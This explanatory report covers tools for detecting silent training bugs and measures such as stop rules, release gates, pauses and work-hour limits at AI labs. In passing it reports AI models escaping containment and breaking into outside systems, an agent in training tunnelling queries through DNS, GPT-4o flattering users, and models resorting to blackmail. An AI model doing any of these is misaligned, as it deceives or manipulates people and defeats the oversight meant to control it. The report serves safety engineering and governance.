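TrainCheck also infers when each rule applies. When a large model is spread over several processors, some weights differ between processors and others are copies that should stay identical. A rule that all weights must match would raise constant false alarms, so TrainCheck learns to apply it only to the copies. This rule catches the fault that BLOOM's engineers missed for ten days. In a small reproduction, the fault began in the second training step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

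Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors to compare TrainCheck with other methods.

| Method | Errors detected out of 20 |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Alarms based on loss, accuracy and size of gradients | 2 |
| Checks on the shapes of arrays | 1 |

TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 silent errors, each within one step of the fault taking effect, and its report identified the exact cause in ten cases. Of the two errors it missed, one made training stop too early and the other saved some weights incorrectly. The conventional alarms caught only two extreme cases, in which the model had stopped learning. The researchers chose the 20 errors themselves and left out poor choices of settings, so the 90% detection rate is probably too high for silent errors in general.

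On 63 programs with no known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six examples, and below 5% with two or three. If that is the share of rules that raise an alarm, a run with 100 rules would produce about two false alarms at most with five or six examples. False alarms can be much more common when the examples are a poor match. In one real case, TrainCheck had learned from a single program for a different kind of model, and 48 of its 100 alarms were false. Jiang and colleagues found these quick to dismiss because they formed obvious groups, such as 26 about a function that the model didn't use, but a tired engineer might dismiss the other 52 as well.

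TrainCheck usually slows training by less than 2%, though one toy program took 1.6 times as long. It learns its rules in advance, which took up to 38 hours. Six example programs produced about 3,000 rules, which the researchers cut to the 100 most useful.

TrainCheck can't inspect code that PyTorch has compiled for speed, or code in languages other than Python. To save space, it stores a short fingerprint of each table of numbers instead of the numbers themselves, which shows whether two tables are identical but not whether their values make sense. It would probably have missed the averaging error, because the formula gave wrong values without skipping any step, and the example programs might have contained the same error. A training run with a reversed reward would also satisfy all the rules described here, because it would still clear the gradients and change the weights.

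In March 2026, Jiang and Huang presented the tool in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* to engineers who run large systems. They argued that methods for monitoring training have not kept up with its importance, since a large run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

### Comparing training with a trusted copy

Other tools check numerical results. *TTrace* runs the model on a single processor with trusted code, then compares the intermediate results with those from the full set of processors. Developers need to change fewer than ten lines of their program to use it. Wen and colleagues describe tools from 2026, including nnTrace, which makes a similar comparison for one training step, and OpGuard, which searches two comparable runs for the first operation whose results differ. For simpler projects, *torchtest2* runs several basic checks of a PyTorch model in a single call.

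Wen and colleagues see a weakness in comparing one run of a framework with another, because both may contain the same faulty code for a new model. Amazon's system, Plumbline, uses the model's official release as the reference wherever it can. Several of its checks are simple:

- Before loading a model, it fills every weight with a marker meaning "not a number", so any weight that the loading code skips is easy to find.
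- It trains for one step with a learning rate of zero and exports the model, which should then be identical to the original.
- It saves a run, resumes it and compares the two states exactly. In GLM-5.3-Flash, this revealed an optimiser that had lost count of its steps.
- It recalculates the loss and the changes to the weights with more precise arithmetic. Because it divides by the total number of tokens, this check should catch the averaging error.

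Gradients need some tolerance, because rounding makes even correct ones differ slightly. For each part of the model, Plumbline computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the training code, g_ref is the reference gradient, and the bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. The part fails if s is more than four times the ordinary variation, which Plumbline measures from repeated runs and from rounding. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, parts with no known defect reached up to 3.44 times that variation, and the defective parts that failed started at 4.35. The limit separates the two groups, but not by much, and the next model could fall on the wrong side of it.

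Checks of single parts were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, and they can also need little machine time. One fault crashed a run on eight machines, and Plumbline traced it with a check that used about half an hour of one machine's time. On another company's platform, engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a serious training failure.

Plumbline can't assess code without a trusted reference. No suitable one was available for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the time, so Plumbline couldn't assess its layers. It records such results as inconclusive, never as a pass, which is a sensible rule for any check whose results people may read in a hurry. None of its checks tests whether a reward is correct, so a team doing reinforcement learning would still need the reward tests.

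At Amazon, a coding agent chooses which checks to run and investigates failures, while a person approves its plan and confirms each problem. Wen and colleagues intend to automate more of this process. The rules for passing are fixed for each version of the system, and the agent can't change them. This prevents both the agent and a tired engineer from loosening a limit to get a run started.

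## Stopping runs, gating releases and limiting hours

A check that finds a fault is useful only if somebody can stop the run or hold back the finished model. Both take time, which is scarcest just before a release.

### Toyota's cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, each worker could reach a cord, the *andon cord* that OpenAI's researchers mentioned after their reversed reward in 2019. Workers didn't need permission to pull it, or proof that anything was wrong. When a worker saw a fault and pulled the cord, a team leader came to look. The line stopped only if they couldn't fix the fault before the car reached the end of that work station.

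Stopping on a suspicion can make sense for a training run too. Suppose a run should last 30 days, and on day 3 an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the reward code is faulty. Stopping to check takes six hours. If the code is faulty and the team finds out only at the end, it wastes another 27 days. The expected loss from carrying on is 5% of 27 days, or about 32 hours, which is much more than the six hours needed to check. Checking would be worthwhile at any probability above about 1%.

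For the engineer, though, keeping quiet is safer if stopping a healthy run earns a reprimand and nobody traces a missed fault back to the person who had doubts. Similarly, developers in Austin's model take shortcuts because admitting a delay makes them look bad. Giving people the authority to stop a run helps only if they face little penalty for a false alarm.

### OpenAI's September stop

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Under a new rule, on-call staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the monitoring system's most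 serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule suits tired people because doubt is enough to stop the run. An engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning and can't make sense of it doesn't have to prove that something is wrong before stopping.

On Sunday 20 September, an agent in training on a search task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand after another two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the stop came about two hours later than the August rule allowed.

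OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The company said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more simulated attacks on the system (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). A condition like this protects better than a fixed date because a team that is behind can't meet it by waiting. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

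OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models used in research, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, explains that the system halts output in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

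With this system and the 30-minute rule, an escape like September's should last at most about 46 minutes: 15 for the alert, 30 for the decision and less than one for the halt. September's lasted about 168 minutes. Nearly all of the 46 minutes would be spent noticing and deciding, so a faster halt would save almost no time. A fast halt also doesn't help with an error that sets off no alert, such as the DeepSpeed error, which lasted a year and a half during which nobody had a reason to stop anything.

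### Gates before staff use and release

A release gate is a point that a model cannot pass until somebody has reviewed the evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is inadequate.

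The gate before staff use is easy to underrate because the public never sees it. During research, the model works in an isolated environment. Once employees use it for work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. A model that learned something bad from faulty reward code could then write the next model's reward code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. OpenAI also sends its most capable models to outside testers before public release.

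OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doesn't claim to have reached it.

A safety case for a training run could state, for example, that the reward has the right sign, that no grader can read the model's reasoning and that every intended dataset is present, with a test result for each claim. Testing the last claim would have given someone at Anthropic a reason to look for the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training. But a safety case with weak tests is unreliable, and a team in a hurry can copy most of the document from the previous model's.

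Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review as a gate before employees began to use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely. That allows time for a good deal of automated testing. Four people each reading one sample a minute for eight hours could also read 1,920 samples, which gives about a 98% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.2% of episodes, provided they would recognise it. But a day is too short to find behaviour that appears only after weeks of ordinary use, or to fix much of what the review finds.

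### GPT-4o and Grok

Two failures in 2025 show that a release gate can exist and still not work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached users on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. By its account, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because people tend to like being flattered, so sycophancy itself could raise the score.

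The expert testers could report a problem but couldn't stop the launch. Giving each of them a veto, however, could also block good updates. Suppose five testers try every update, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault and a 5% chance of objecting to an update that is fine.

| Rule | Faulty updates stopped | Good updates stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks the release | 83% | 23% |
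| Two objections block the release | 47% | 2% |

A company would soon abandon a rule that blocked nearly a quarter of its good updates. Toyota's arrangement is a sensible compromise because one person can call for a closer look, but the line stops only if the problem remains afterward. For GPT-4o, a closer look might have meant spending a day or two testing the model for flattery.

The other failure was at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, circumventing its review process. It promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and new measures to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.

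Getting round a review looks more like a decision than a slip caused by fatigue, even given the hour. The failure was that one employee could get round it at all. A company can set its systems to reject any change that a second person hasn't approved, with an emergency override that immediately notifies others. The same setting would protect reward code, where an unreviewed change may have no visible effect for months.

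### What a delay gives people time to do

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a further experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

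The last column of this table is a judgement about what a team could realistically check in each period.

| Measure | Length | Checking that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for serious alerts | 30 minutes | Reading the transcript behind one alert |
| Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Automated tests and a large sample of episodes |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Closing a known gap and attacking the repaired system |
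| Anthropic's wait before research use | 14 days | Following up odd test results |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | Small training runs with and without a suspected fault |

Even six weeks is shorter than some repairs. Anthropic needed several months to work out how to stop its models from resorting to blackmail.

Critics doubt that the delay slows AI down much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The median estimate from its model is that the six-week delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI took over more and more of AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two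 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, but he stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

A six-week delay gives an engineer six weeks to check a data pipeline, even if it postpones dangerous abilities by only three days. Its effect on coding errors depends on whether anyone uses the time for checking. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from work on capabilities to alignment and safety. If the release date doesn't move, starting late leaves less time for testing at the end.

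### Whether caution costs the lead

The usual objection to these measures is that a careful developer who slows down will lose its lead to a careless one. Amodei takes this risk seriously, and writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company is also better able to draw others towards good practice, so losing the lead could make the whole industry less careful.

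He concedes in the same essay that a company can set an example without being ahead, though a weaker one, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing pushes its rivals to race too, and that its safety standards are still too low for its example to make up for this.

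The commercial cost may also be smaller than companies fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have expected worse. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back for four months, and the company was still at the frontier afterwards.

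According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI accepts that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, so it proposes that all developers should have to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds. It leaves open where the first threshold would be and how to pass it. The same logic applies to Austin's two programmers, who would both be better off if neither took shortcuts. Lifland thinks that rules within one country are not enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

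The objection is much stronger against a pause of years than against the checks that catch coding errors, because no developer would plausibly lose its lead by running those checks. Testing the sign of a reward takes minutes, and Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable check for exposed reasoning in a couple of person-weeks.

### Work-hour limits at nuclear plants

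None of these measures limits how long the engineers work. American nuclear plants have such limits for operators, maintenance workers, guards and others whose mistakes could affect safety. The federal rule, 10 CFR 26.205, requires plants to schedule work so that long, frequent or badly ordered shifts don't leave people impaired by fatigue, and it sets numerical limits. *LS-AA-119-1003 — Calculating Work Hours*, a set of notes on one plant procedure, lists the main limits. The last column compares them with a 90-hour week at an AI company, spread evenly over seven days.

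| | Nuclear limit | 90-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Work in any 24 hours | At most 16 hours | 12.9 hours |
| Work in any 48 hours | At most 26 hours | 25.7 hours |
| Work in any 7 days | At most 72 hours | 90 hours |
| Break between shifts | At least 10 hours | 11.1 hours |
| Longest break in any 9 days | At least 34 hours | 11.1 hours |

The 90-hour week meets every daily limit because no single day is extremely long. It exceeds the weekly limit and lacks the required long break, which amounts to one free day with the nights on either side, such as from ten on Saturday evening until eight on Monday morning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which enforces the rule, confirms both limits. Plants must also provide minimum days off or keep the average week to 54 hours over a period of up to six weeks, so even 70-hour weeks could not continue for long.

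The rule has several exceptions. The limits don't apply during a declared plant emergency, according to the eCFR, and the regulator can waive them for guards when national security requires it. Up to about 30 minutes of unscheduled work from home during a break, such as a phone call, doesn't count towards the total. Plants may also give individual waivers if the extra work is necessary for safety or security. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* explains that a supervisor must first assess the person within the four hours before they would exceed the limit. If the person is likely to become fatigued during the extra hours, the plant must refuse the waiver or set conditions on the work.

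The NRC has also relaxed the limits for whole plants. During the COVID-19 pandemic it was willing to exempt plants that managed fatigue in other ways. *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* describes a 60-day exemption for the Palisades plant from 6 January 2026, which eased the rules on days off and average hours but kept the 72-hour limit.

An AI company could apply similar limits to the people who approve changes to reward code, run safety tests or monitor training at night. The supervisor's assessment would be especially easy to copy, since it takes one conversation before someone starts a second long evening. A missed release date would not qualify for a waiver under the nuclear rule, because it isn't a safety problem. The company would also have to hire more people or cut tasks, because a heavier workload could otherwise cancel the benefit, as in the hospital trials.

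The nuclear figures don't prove that a 72-hour week is safe for a programmer. Plant operators mostly follow written procedures and hand over to the next shift, while a programmer may be the only person who understands a piece of code. A limit on hours might therefore also require a rule that more than one person understands each piece of code.

### Incident reports and outside auditors

A company can ignore its own gates if nobody outside would know. METR and Redwood Research both published their own investigations of OpenAI's July incident, as 日本時事新聞 notes. OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements. Anthropic has begun working with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. This access matters for coding errors because a finished report seldom shows what a grader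 could read.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law mainly covers incidents that cause injury or death, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, so a bug that let reward code read a model's reasoning would probably not qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models it has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

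Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for steps like embedded evaluators throughout the industry. He wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company, along with rigorous testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. Lifland supports both proposals but seriously disagrees with other parts of Amodei's essay.
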